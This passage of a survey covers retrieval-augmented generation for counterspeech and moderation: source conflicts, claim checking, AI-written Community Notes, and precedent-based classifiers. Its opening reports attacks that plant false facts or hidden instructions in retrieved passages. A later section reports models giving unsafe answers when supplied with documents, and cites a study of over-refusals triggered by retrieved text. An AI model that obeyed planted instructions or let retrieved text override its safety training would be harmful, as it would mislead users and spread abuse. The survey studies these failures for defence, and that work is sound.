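Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with older small models and ten Google results, one of which an attacker controlled. It guaranteed a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short free-text answers, whatever the planted passage contained. They also ran attacks on the short-answer questions, using false facts or hidden instructions to the model. The attacker's chosen answer appeared in 37% to 97% of responses from ordinary RAG and 3% to 15% of those from RobustRAG. RobustRAG took 1.2 to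 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, and its guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were planted.

Keywords are a poor basis for a persuasive reply to a hateful post. A counterspeech system could instead use the method to settle a factual question, such as the size of a population, and then give the agreed fact and its source to the model that writes the reply. The method also works less well when an answer requires combining facts from two passages, because the passages may be in different groups.

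### A vote among five passages

Suppose a system is asked how many Muslims lived in the UK in 2016, and it answers separately from each of five invented passages. In the first case, one newspaper has printed a false figure. In the second, two other newspapers have copied it.

| Source | One false passage | Three copies of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | 3 million | 3 million |
| Fact-checker | 3 million | 3 million |
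| Newspaper A | 3 million | 16.9 million |
| Newspaper B | I don't know | 16.9 million |
| Newspaper C | 16.9 million | 16.9 million |
| Votes for 3 million | 3 | 2 |
| Votes for 16.9 million | 1 | 3 |

The vote gives the right figure in the first case and the wrong one in the second. The error can occur without an attack on the system, because newspapers routinely reuse each other's stories.

Credibility weights may not help either. Say the statistics office is right 95% of the time, the fact-checker 90% and each newspaper 85%. A source that is right with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), which gives 19, 9 and 5.67. If only two answers are possible, neither is more likely at the outset, and the sources make mistakes independently, the correct way to combine them is to multiply the odds on each side:

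$$\text{3 million: } 19\times 9=171 \qquad\qquad \text{16.9 million: } 5.67^3\approx 182$$

The false figure wins narrowly, even though the two most reliable sources reject it. The calculation fails because it treats the newspapers' shared mistake as three independent ones. If the newspapers count as one source, the false figure loses by 5.67 to 171.

The true figure probably has only one origin as well, since the fact-checker likely took it from the statistics office. Grouping the passages by origin would then leave one vote on each side, or 19 against 5.67 with the weights. Asking who produced each number and how is then more useful than counting passages. The statistics office can describe its survey. If the newspapers' figure leads back to an article that gives no source, the system should reject it however many times it appears.

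A program can look for copies by comparing wording, links and publication dates. An identical, oddly precise figure is a strong clue, since two people who make separate mistakes are unlikely to arrive at exactly 16,938,000. If a passage cites no source, it is safer not to count it as independent evidence.

### When both sources are right

Sources can conflict without any of them being wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset that tests whether a system can keep several valid answers while rejecting false ones. A question about Michael Jordan's year of birth, for example, has one answer for the basketball player and another for a professor of the same name. The 500 questions average 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each, and an average of 1.7 of those documents are false or irrelevant. A response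 counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers, writes a combined one and explains it. The agents then read that explanation and can revise their answers. This repeats for up to three rounds, stopping early if no answer changes. The table compares MADAM-RAG with putting all the documents in one prompt. FaithEval is a set of questions, each with conflicting documents but only one right answer.

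| Model | RAMDocs, one prompt (%) | RAMDocs, debate (%) | FaithEval, one prompt (%) | FaithEval, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6 | 26.4 | 38.5 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 28.0 | 21.0 | 38.5 |

Debate helped much more when there was a single right answer. On RAMDocs, even the best system failed on nearly two thirds of the questions. Raising the number of false documents per question from one to three cut the one-prompt score by 46%, and the debate score also fell but stayed higher. The agents receive no credibility ratings, so they can judge a claim only by its content, the other answers and the model's own knowledge. With five documents, three rounds take up to 18 model calls.

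Moderation systems can resolve many conflicts between sources more easily by checking what each one measured. If one report gives 84,000 asylum seekers and another gives 52,000, the first may count applications and the second successful ones. The reply can then include both figures with their definitions and years.

If the conflict remains, the system should state it, but models often fail to do this unprompted. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to conflicts with no named source, only one of the 13 models gave it an average probability above 50%. A program should therefore compare the separate answers and tell the writing model about any disagreement. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses a follow-up prompt of this kind to show the model the conflicting evidence and have it consider each source's quality, recency and credibility.

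How a reply should handle conflicting sources depends on whether the disagreement affects the post's claim. If a post claims 17 million and the estimates are 2.8 and 3.3 million, both contradict it, and the reply can give the range. If the post's figure falls between two sound estimates, the reply should not call it false. The reply should not present a planted page or an untraceable number as a second opinion, because that would give the hateful claim undeserved credibility.

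### Who decides which sources are credible

On contested political questions, the choice of sources can effectively decide the answer. Wan and colleagues point out that people judge websites differently and may not want a model to decide for them which ones to trust.

One argument for a fixed list is that some ranking will exist anyway. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested already favoured governments and newspapers, though no builder had chosen that order. A published list at least lets outsiders see the choice and object to it. Institutions also tend to have stated methods, named staff and a corrections procedure, which anonymous posts usually lack. An NGO also has good reason to choose the evidence used in replies it signs.

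Critics of such lists can answer that institutions are often parties to the dispute. If a post accuses a government of hiding crime figures, quoting the government will do little to persuade anyone who suspects it. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they argue that no ranking is perfect for all contexts. Lobbyists can capture an institution, and members of a marginalised group may be more credible than officials about how officials treat them. A list that always ranks the police above a community group would decide a complaint about police harassment in the police's favour before anyone had read the evidence.

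Relying on professional fact-checkers shifts the problem of deciding what is true to them but does not solve it. RAGuard treats PolitiFact's verdicts as the truth and reduces their six-point scale to true or false, leaving out claims in the middle. That is convenient for a benchmark, but many political claims belong in the middle. A moderation system that did the same would apply one organisation's judgement to everybody.

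Letting users pick their own trusted sources would respect their differences, but a person who trusts only hostile sites would never receive a correction. This approach would be worse for moderation verdicts, because the same post could break the rules for one user and not for another. Always presenting both sides avoids having to choose between sources, but it treats a well-supported finding and a fabrication as equals.

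The arguments against a single ranking of sources seem stronger than those against having any list. Credibility depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, although newspapers usually outrank individuals. A builder can approve sources for particular kinds of claim and require evidence from outside the dispute when an institution is defending its own conduct. The reasons for each decision should be public, and both the groups that posts attack and people who think the list is politically biased should be able to challenge them.

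It also helps to separate the factual part of a post from the political part. A statistics office can report how many people applied for asylum last year, but whether that is too many is a political judgement. Sources cannot settle that question, and a reply should not present the statistic as an answer to it.

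## Writing from the evidence and checking the result

Even when given good passages, a model can misinterpret them, fail to use them or add claims they don't support. A carefully arranged prompt makes these errors less likely, and comparing the draft with its sources can catch many of those that remain.

### Full text or summaries

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, tested how much the form of a retrieved text matters. They gave four small open models 2,391 questions, each with five Wikipedia pages, at least one of which contained the answer. They kept the pages the same and compared the original text with 13 altered versions, including extracts, summaries, paraphrases and lists of facts. They also measured each version's answer retention, which is how often a page that contained the answer still supported it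 after the change. The table shows some of the results for Qwen 3.5 9B.

| What the model received | Length (% of original) | Answer retention (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pages | – | – | 40.0 |
| Original pages | 100 | 98.6 | 81.3 |
| Paraphrases | 105.3 | 99.2 | 81.2 |
| Summaries of every section | 28.1 | 94.4 | 76.8 |
| Very short summaries written for the question | 1.7 | 95.2 | 80.8 |
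| Short extracts chosen by BM25 | 3.6 | 52.8 | 60.7 |
| Only the page with the answer | – | – | 87.6 |

Wording and length made little difference as long as the text still contained the answer. The very short summaries scored 20 points higher than BM25 extracts of similar length because the extracts often left out the answer. For three of the four models, no altered version significantly beat the original pages. The exception was Mistral-Nemo, which handled the full set of pages poorly and did better with most of the shorter versions. Removing the four other pages helped Qwen more than any rewriting did, so a builder should improve the selection of passages before working on their wording or length.

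In counterspeech, the equivalent of the answer is the fact that the reply needs, such as a population figure with its year and country. The summarising prompt should therefore include the post's claim, which Damo and colleagues' prompt did not. The builder can then compare 50 summaries with their passages and count how many lost the figure, the date or the correction of a false claim. If the passages are single paragraphs, skipping the summaries is simpler. If the system does use summaries, it should still keep the original passages and check the draft against them, because checking against a summary would miss any error that the summary introduced.

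### Order, labels and instructions

There is less evidence on how to order the passages. Cuconasu and colleagues got better answers when the right passage was next to the question than when it was in the middle of many distracting ones. A sensible default is to put the strongest passage next to the post, then test other orders with the chosen model.

Each passage should carry a number and its publisher, date and document type, so that the model can cite it and a program can check the citation.

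Instructions can do harm if they force the model to use everything. Martone and colleagues prompted their model to draw equally on a fact-check and an NGO report when writing replies based on both. That works when a person has chosen both documents, but after an automatic search it would push useless passages into the reply. A safer prompt tells the model to use only passages that bear on the post's claim, to cite one after every factual statement, and to report when none of them helps. Such instructions have limited effect, however. In Shi and colleagues' maths experiment, telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

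### Placing passages in the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Retrieved passages normally go into the prompt, ahead of that reasoning. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Passage Injection, which puts the passages inside the reasoning instead. Reasoning models often notice and correct their own mistakes, and the method is intended to make them examine the passages in the same way.

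Placing passages there also requires an instruction there on how to use them. To separate the two effects, Tang and colleagues tested a version that moved only the instruction and left the passages in the prompt. The table gives average F1 scores (word overlap with the correct answers, out of 100) on four question sets, with five passages from a BM25 search.

| Model | No passages | Passages in the prompt | Only the instruction moved | Passage Injection |
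|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.4 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.5 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

Passage Injection had the best average for every model. But for the two smaller Qwen models, just moving the instruction produced nearly four fifths of the gain. The DeepSeek model, which had been trained to imitate another model's reasoning, gained little from either change.

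Tang and colleagues then tested two kinds of bad passages. For random noise, they gave the model three unrelated passages. For counterfactual noise, they took a passage that contained the answer and replaced key names with wrong ones of the same type. Passage Injection beat ordinary prompting with both kinds, especially with counterfactual passages. Moving only the instruction helped less. When the models received only correct passages, Passage Injection and ordinary prompting performed about equally, except that the smallest model did better with Passage Injection.

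In the paper's example, a passage places Northern Ireland in the United States, and the model rejects this because it contradicts what it learned in training. A model probably can't catch an error in last year's asylum figures this way, since they may not have been in its training data. The method also requires control over the text of the model's reasoning. This is easy with an open model, but many commercial services don't allow it.

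### Checking a reply claim by claim

The usual automatic check relies on entailment. A model reads a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The three probabilities add up to 1. For a claim c and passages p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, a simple support score is

$$\text{support}(c)=\max_i P(\text{entailment}\mid p_i,c)$$

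A draft reply by GPT-4o mini in Martone and colleagues' study shows what such a check can and cannot establish. The post it answered complained about people entering the country without checks and added that even Obama had called this unfair. The fact-checker who revised the reply marked two relevant passages in the source article. Passage 1 confirms that the quotation is real and comes from a 2005 news conference on immigration, when Obama was a senator from Illinois. Passage 2 reports that in a longer clip he says that "securing the borders alone does not solve immigration management". A careful reader who compared the draft with these passages would find the following.

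| Claim in the draft | Evidence in the two passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obama expressed concerns about immigration | He spoke about it, but passage 1 does not give his view | Neutral |
| He expressed a need for stronger borders | Neither passage says this directly | Neutral |
| He said that securing the borders is not a complete solution | Passage 2 quotes him saying so | Entailed |
| Successful policy balances security with recognition of what immigrants contribute | None | Neutral |

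The three neutral results need different responses. The claims about Obama's concerns and about stronger borders are probably true, since the article confirms the quotation. The checker should look for the quotation in the full text. The sentence about successful policy is a political opinion that no passage could prove. The fact-checker deleted it because it broke the guidelines for fact-checks, kept the other claims, and added Obama's office and the year.

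Suppose the draft had also included an invented claim that 70% of Illinois voters agreed with Obama. The result would again be neutral, because neither passage mentions voters. Neutral means only that the passage neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so a filter that rejects only contradicted claims will let through any invention on a subject the passages do not cover. The average neutral probability of 0.65 in Damo and colleagues' results is therefore not evidence of accuracy.

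The safer rule is to require entailment for every factual claim and send neutral claims to a person or delete them. Opinions and expressions of sympathy need a different check, since no source has to support them. The program should also score each claim separately. If three claims have support scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.05, the average is a fairly high 0.64, even though one claim has almost no support.

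Checking against one passage at a time can cause the opposite error, which is to reject a claim that the passages support together. The edited reply implies that Obama made the remark about borders in 2005. Passage 1 gives the year and passage 2 gives the remark, so neither supports the whole claim alone. If no single passage is enough, the program should check the claim against the passages together.

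A citation check uses the same test but compares each claim only with the passage the reply cites for it. A true statement can have the wrong citation, and a reader who follows the link will then find nothing to support it. The program should also confirm that the link works and that the page still contains the passage.

### Repeated slurs and stereotypes

A reply that copies its source word for word passes an entailment check, even if the source is hostile. XNLG's copied sentence about making war on Islam's supporters would have passed. The system therefore needs a separate check for hostile content.

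A word list catches most plain slurs. For stereotypes, a program can run the entailment test with the reply as the evidence and the post's accusation as the claim. "Many Muslims are invading, but most are peaceful" would fail because it accepts the accusation. "Muslims are not invading" would pass, although it still repeats the idea of an invasion. A reviewer, or a language model with a suitable prompt, should check whether the poster could quote any sentence of the reply on its own as agreement. A reply that opens with the correct fact often doesn't need to restate the accusation.

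### Retrieval and unsafe output

Retrieved text can also weaken a model's safety training. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight models produced markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for six models, as judged by another model, Llama Guard 2.

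| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they appeared for only 5.3% of the questions, so 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with documents that the judges had classed as safe. Gemma's low figure is misleading because the model was poor at using documents and also refused 22% of harmless questions.

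An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents, and found two patterns. Some models used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as drawing on a document about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Other models added harmful details from their own knowledge, although the prompt told them to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly involves questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources. Even one document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse.

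A later test found a less general effect. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic that lacked it, or random harmless documents. All five models were least safe when the documents included the answer. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the information and then supplied harmful instructions. Random documents gave the safest results, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the problem.

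The disagreement may come partly from the documents. An and colleagues classed a document as unsafe only if two AI judges agreed, so some of their "safe" documents may have contained part of a harmful answer. The models also differed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and avoided commercial ones because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. It is unclear how far the effect persists in the leading models of late 2026. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies AI agents that search the web. The harmful content in its agents' responses came from the model and not from the page, which supports one of the earlier explanations.

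These experiments used requests for harmful help, which differ from instructions to oppose a hateful post. The closest parallel is the speech promoting climate denial, because the model used a rebuttal of climate denial to argue for it. A builder should run safety tests with typical passages in the prompt, since a model that is safe without them may not be safe with them. Test results also depend on the safety judge. On hate-speech questions, Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that WildGuard flagged 25.0% of answers and LlamaGuard 15.5%.

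The same tests should count unnecessary refusals. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that harmful text in retrieved passages can make a model refuse a harmless request. Counterspeech systems are vulnerable to this because reports on discrimination often quote the abuse they document.

### What experts change

Martone and colleagues measured how much work remains after a model has written from good sources. Their fact-checkers and NGO operators reviewed 324 replies and left 40% unchanged. For the rest, the extent of editing is

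$$\text{HTER}=\frac{\text{words inserted, deleted or replaced}+\text{phrases moved}}{\text{words in the edited reply}}$$

Ten changes in a reply that ends up 40 words long give a score of 0.25. A score above 0.4 means editing took about as much effort as writing a new reply.

| Source of the reply | Editors | Replies | Share edited (%) | HTER of edited replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check | Fact-checkers | 108 | 45.4 | 0.474 |
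| NGO report | NGO operators | 108 | 73.1 | 0.360 |
| Both | Fact-checkers | 32 | 43.8 | 0.292 |
| Both | NGO operators | 76 | 68.4 | 0.352 |

Fact-checkers edited less often than NGO operators, but when they changed a reply based on a fact-check, they tended to rewrite it. Each group did somewhat less editing on replies based on both sources.

Many of the changes were stylistic. Experts split long sentences and removed stock phrases. They most often deleted "claim" and "false" from replies based on fact-checks, and "important" and "recognize" from those based on NGO reports. They also added context, as in the Obama reply, and mostly took it from the fact-check when both sources were available. HTER does not distinguish correcting an error from smoothing a phrase, so these figures do not show how many drafts contained factual mistakes.

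Six evaluators then compared the most heavily edited replies with the model's originals. In 99 comparisons, they preferred the edited version 68 times for following the guidelines, 64 times for giving precise and complete information, and 63 times for sounding natural. They preferred the model's version about a third of the time.

The experts spent 44 hours in total, or about 8 minutes per reply, and they already had the right documents. At that rate, one person could review about 50 replies in a seven-hour day, or far fewer if they also had to find the evidence.

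### AI-written Community Notes on X

Community Notes on X is a large live system in which people judge AI-written text before the public sees it. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. X's developer guide limits notes to 280 characters and requires a link to a source. AI programs have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour.

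*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme, describes the checks that come before rating. A new AI writer has to submit 50 trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for harassment and abuse. Another model estimates whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these entry checks tests whether the linked page supports the note.

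The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, adds its own filters. For posts with images or video, one filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that a picture is out of context, the source must contain that exact picture. Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in its largest feed, submitted notes for 8,981 of them and had notes approved for 946. The filters mainly predict whether raters will approve a note, so the rejected drafts were not necessarily false.

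Across the whole programme, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of the ratings. Some months after the launch, when the Columbia Journalism Review reported on them, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of visible notes each day. *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's community notes* (Indicator, 2026) reports that their share had reached half by May 2026, and objects that a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers now holds much of the power that the programme had promised to ordinary users.

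*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* evaluates an AI writer that its researchers ran for three months, comparing 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes. Only 13.1% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18.0% of the human notes, but the AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

Raters could also attach reasons to their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%). When they criticised a note, they marked AI and human notes as incorrect at about the same rate (24.0% and 22.6%). But they were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the program had corrected a joke or an opinion. A counterspeech system could make the same mistake, and checking claims against sources would not prevent it.

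X has also tried letting raters improve the text. In Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, a model writes a draft and revises it after people comment. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. The model most often adopted factual corrections and additional context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. Feedback made the notes more helpful overall, especially when it challenged the draft's main claim. But fewer of these notes reached the public than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

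Approval by raters is evidence that people with different views find a note useful, but a false statement that both sides believe could still pass. Approval also takes time, and according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. X tries to save its raters' time by tying each AI writer's daily limit to its record. A writer with a net approval rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. An NGO could likewise let its system draft only as many replies as staff can check that day, starting with the posts that are spreading fastest.

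## Retrieving policies and past decisions to support a verdict

A verdict depends on what a particular platform allows, whereas a reply depends on facts about the world. Without retrieval, a model asked whether a post is hateful applies whatever mixture of standards it picked up in training. Retrieving the platform's hate speech policy lets the model check the post against a specific rule, and retrieving past decisions lets it compare the post with similar cases that moderators have already decided. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* likens rules to civil law, which relies on written codes, and precedents to common law, which relies on earlier rulings.

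Written rules are seldom enough. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) notes that guidelines can be vague or contradictory, and that moderators often follow unwritten community norms. Past decisions show how people applied the rules, including any mistakes they made.

Policies and libraries of past decisions also differ in size. Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words, TikTok's 10,600 and Meta's 26,300, so a platform could often put its whole policy in the prompt, but it would have to search a library of 40,000 past cases for the relevant ones.

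### Class-RAG

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind from Meta. The system screens requests to generative AI and was tested on prompts for image generators, not social media posts. For each new prompt, an embedding search finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones. A small Llama 3 model, fine-tuned for the task, receives the prompt and the four examples, each with its label and a short explanation. The prompt's score is the probability the model gives to the answer "unsafe".

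The equal numbers guard against language models' known tendency to favour whichever answer is most common among the examples in their prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studies this majority-label bias in a model that marks answers and measures it as a change in how often the model answers "yes". Suppose a post reads "My uncle says Muslims are invading. What nonsense." The four nearest cases may all be removed posts that made the claim seriously. A quota ensures that the prompt also includes the nearest allowed posts. If one of them quotes the claim to reject it, the model can compare the new post with both kinds.

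Chen and colleagues scored Class-RAG by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over the levels of recall that different cutoffs would give and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On new prompts from the dataset that supplied its training examples, Class-RAG scored 1.000, but so did a fine-tuned Llama 3 without retrieval. On a different dataset, I2P++, Class-RAG scored 0.229, below the 0.361 of WPIE, an older Meta moderation model. Chen and colleagues then added 1,691 examples to the library without any retraining, and Class-RAG's score rose to 0.791.

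Those examples came from parts of I2P++ and a second test dataset set aside for the purpose. The result therefore shows how quickly the system can adapt once someone has collected and labelled examples of the new content. It is weak evidence of how the system handles content unlike anything in the library.

Dissimilar examples may even lower performance. The system's score on I2P++, averaged over ordinary and deliberately garbled prompts, was 0.303 with no examples and 0.235 with four from the original library. Adding 212 examples from the two test datasets raised the score to 0.501, and adding all 1,691 raised it to 0.677. The 212 examples produced 60% of the gain from the full set, which is encouraging for a team that can label only a few hundred cases.

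In another test, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The verdict changed to "unsafe" for 99.5% of safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.3% of unsafe prompts. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. With this model, relabelling cases can tighten a rule much more easily than relax one.

### CaseLaw

*Case as Judge*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, describes a system called CaseLaw that lets the precedents decide directly. It works as follows:

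1. A model called NoteCap, which the researchers trained on 100,000 annotated posts, reads the post's text, images and video, with a transcript of any speech. It fills in a fixed form with six to eight suspicious passages copied word for word, the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression, such as a complaint.
2. The program embeds the form and finds the 16 most similar cases in the library.
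3. Every case has its own similarity threshold. A case votes for its label only if its similarity to the new post reaches that threshold.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the program picks the one whose voting cases are more similar to the post on average.
5. If no case reaches its threshold, or a tie remains, the post goes to a human moderator.

In symbols, the number of votes for a label ℓ is

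$$n_\ell=\left|\{\,i:\ s_i\ge\tau_i\ \text{and}\ y_i=\ell\,\}\right|$$

where s<sub>i</sub> is the cosine similarity between the post and case i, τ<sub>i</sub> is that case's threshold and y<sub>i</sub> is its current label. Each case also stores the reason for the original decision. The reason has no effect on the vote, but an auditor can read it.

In a test on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, embedding the form instead of the raw post raised precision for safe posts from 66.0% to 85.6%. Embedding a summary gave 73.0%. Copying suspicious passages word for word probably helps because a summary can lose the phrase that makes a post hostile. General-purpose models can fill in the form too, but their answers vary between runs. Over five runs, the five nearest cases never changed with NoteCap, but with general-purpose models they changed for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and on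 whether the posts were safe.

The developers set each case's similarity threshold using posts with known labels, balancing the violations the case helps to catch against the safe posts it wrongly flags. Cases with implicit hostility get higher thresholds, so they vote only on very similar posts. But the developers had only 5,000 posts to set thresholds for 40,000 cases. An average case would be among the 16 nearest cases for just two of those posts, so many thresholds may be based on very few close comparisons.

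### Counting the votes

Here is an invented vote among five neighbours instead of 16. "High" means a high risk of breaking the policy.

| Case | Similarity | Threshold | Label | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.90 | High | High |
| B | 0.88 | 0.90 | High | None |
| C | 0.86 | 0.80 | Safe | Safe |
| D | 0.84 | 0.85 | High | None |
| E | 0.80 | 0.75 | Safe | Safe |

"Safe" wins by two votes to one, although three of the five neighbours, including the closest, are "high". That may be the right result. If the verdicts in B and D each depended on a single insinuating phrase, a post that is merely similar may well lack that phrase.

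A small change in one threshold would also reverse the verdict. Lowering B's threshold from 0.90 to 0.87 would give "high" a second vote and tie it with "safe". "High" would then win because its two cases have a higher average similarity (0.895) than the two "safe" cases (0.83).

CaseLaw treats a 2–1 vote like a unanimous one. A builder could instead send a post to a person when fewer than three cases vote or the winning margin is a single vote. *Case as Judge* does not report how many posts its own rule referred to people. Each referral counts as a miss in its recall figures, which average 83.9% across the four labels, so the referral rate averaged at most about 16%.

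### Before and after a policy change

The researchers tested CaseLaw on 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts about conflict between men and women. Twenty moderators sorted the posts into safe, low, mid and high risk. The policy then changed to exempt sadness or frustration without hostility, constructive advice, legal education, and factual accounts of one individual. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

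The table gives precision and recall, each averaged over the four risk levels with equal weight.

| System | Before the change (%) | After the change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Model with retrieved cases, labels never updated | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Model with the policy and no cases | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |

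CaseLaw was already about 5 points ahead of Class-RAG, and the gap grew to about 17. But the systems do not seem to have received the same update. CaseLaw's library got the new labels, while the system in the fourth row kept its old ones by design. *Case as Judge* calls Class-RAG's library "editable" but does not say that anyone edited it, and it does not mention retraining the fine-tuned model.

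A rough calculation suggests that Class-RAG kept applying the old labels. If a system labels 79% of posts correctly and nobody updates it, then after the change it will still be correct on about 79% of the four fifths of posts whose labels stayed the same, and on very few of the others. That comes to about 65% overall, and Class-RAG scored 66%. The same calculation for the fine-tuned model gives about 63%, slightly below its actual 65%.

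Another possible cause is that all four exemptions lowered a post's risk level, and Class-RAG's classifier had not readily followed "safe" labels in the earlier test. A fair comparison would give both systems the new labels and also run CaseLaw with the old ones to measure how much the relabelling contributed.

Relabelling also takes moderators' time, and *Case as Judge* does not report how much. Its method finds the affected cases by embedding and keyword search, then has moderators check each one and update its label and reason. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in the library needed a new label. Suppose the search returned 16,000 candidates and each took 30 seconds to check. The work would take about 133 hours, or roughly a day for 20 moderators. A large platform can afford that, and it is probably cheaper than building a new training set. A small platform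 might prefer to edit its written policy.

The experiment probably did not test the search for affected cases, because every post already had both an old and a new label. In practice, any affected case that the search misses keeps its label from the old policy, and that label still counts toward new verdicts.

### Editing the written policy

Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, tested the other approach. Their company, Contextual AI, built the Contextual Policy Engine, which searches a detailed hate speech policy for the parts relevant to a post. A language model then decides whether the post breaks the policy, names the type and target of the hate, and explains the decision. They ran three experiments and used F1 to measure performance in the first two. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

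The first used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 template-based test sentences such as "Muslims belong in a zoo". The engine scored 0.988, slightly below OpenAI's hate speech filter at 0.996.

For the second, Willats and colleagues added three groups to the policy's list of protected identities: Trump voters, homeless people, and furries, who are fans of human-like animal characters. On 1,380 new sentences about these groups, the engine scored 0.972. OpenAI's hate filter scored 0.923 and Google's Perspective 0.143, but users cannot change which groups either filter protects. When a flag in any harm category counted, OpenAI's filter scored 0.968, so the engine beat a system without access to the new policy by only 0.004.

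The third experiment removed the three groups from the policy one at a time. The engine then correctly allowed between 97% and 99% of the sentences about the removed group. But removing furries lowered its detection of hateful sentences about Trump voters from 94.1% to 86.4%, and removing homeless people lowered it to 85.0%. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions in the policy caused these drops. An edit to one rule can evidently change how a model applies another, so a platform should retest the whole policy after every edit.

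These experiments show that a model can follow an edited policy without retraining. But Willats and colleagues did not test the same model with the full policy in its prompt, so the results do not show that searching the policy helps. The template sentences are also far blunter than most disputed posts.

### Rules, precedents or both

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared giving models a written policy with giving them past decisions as examples, using 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of examples. The researchers judged only 2.7% of the posts unsafe, so a single post could account for the difference. But using examples cost 2.7 times as much as using the policy with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6, partly because the examples included images.

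The best examples were the most typical ones, meaning the posts closest to the average of all posts with the same label. Choosing the posts most similar to the one under review did much worse, because models began to flag harmless posts, often as "rude". This may be because the prompt contained ten examples for each violation label, of which Bluesky mainly uses nine, but only ten safe posts, which were the same for every post under review. The model therefore saw each harmless post alongside dozens of similar posts that were all violations.

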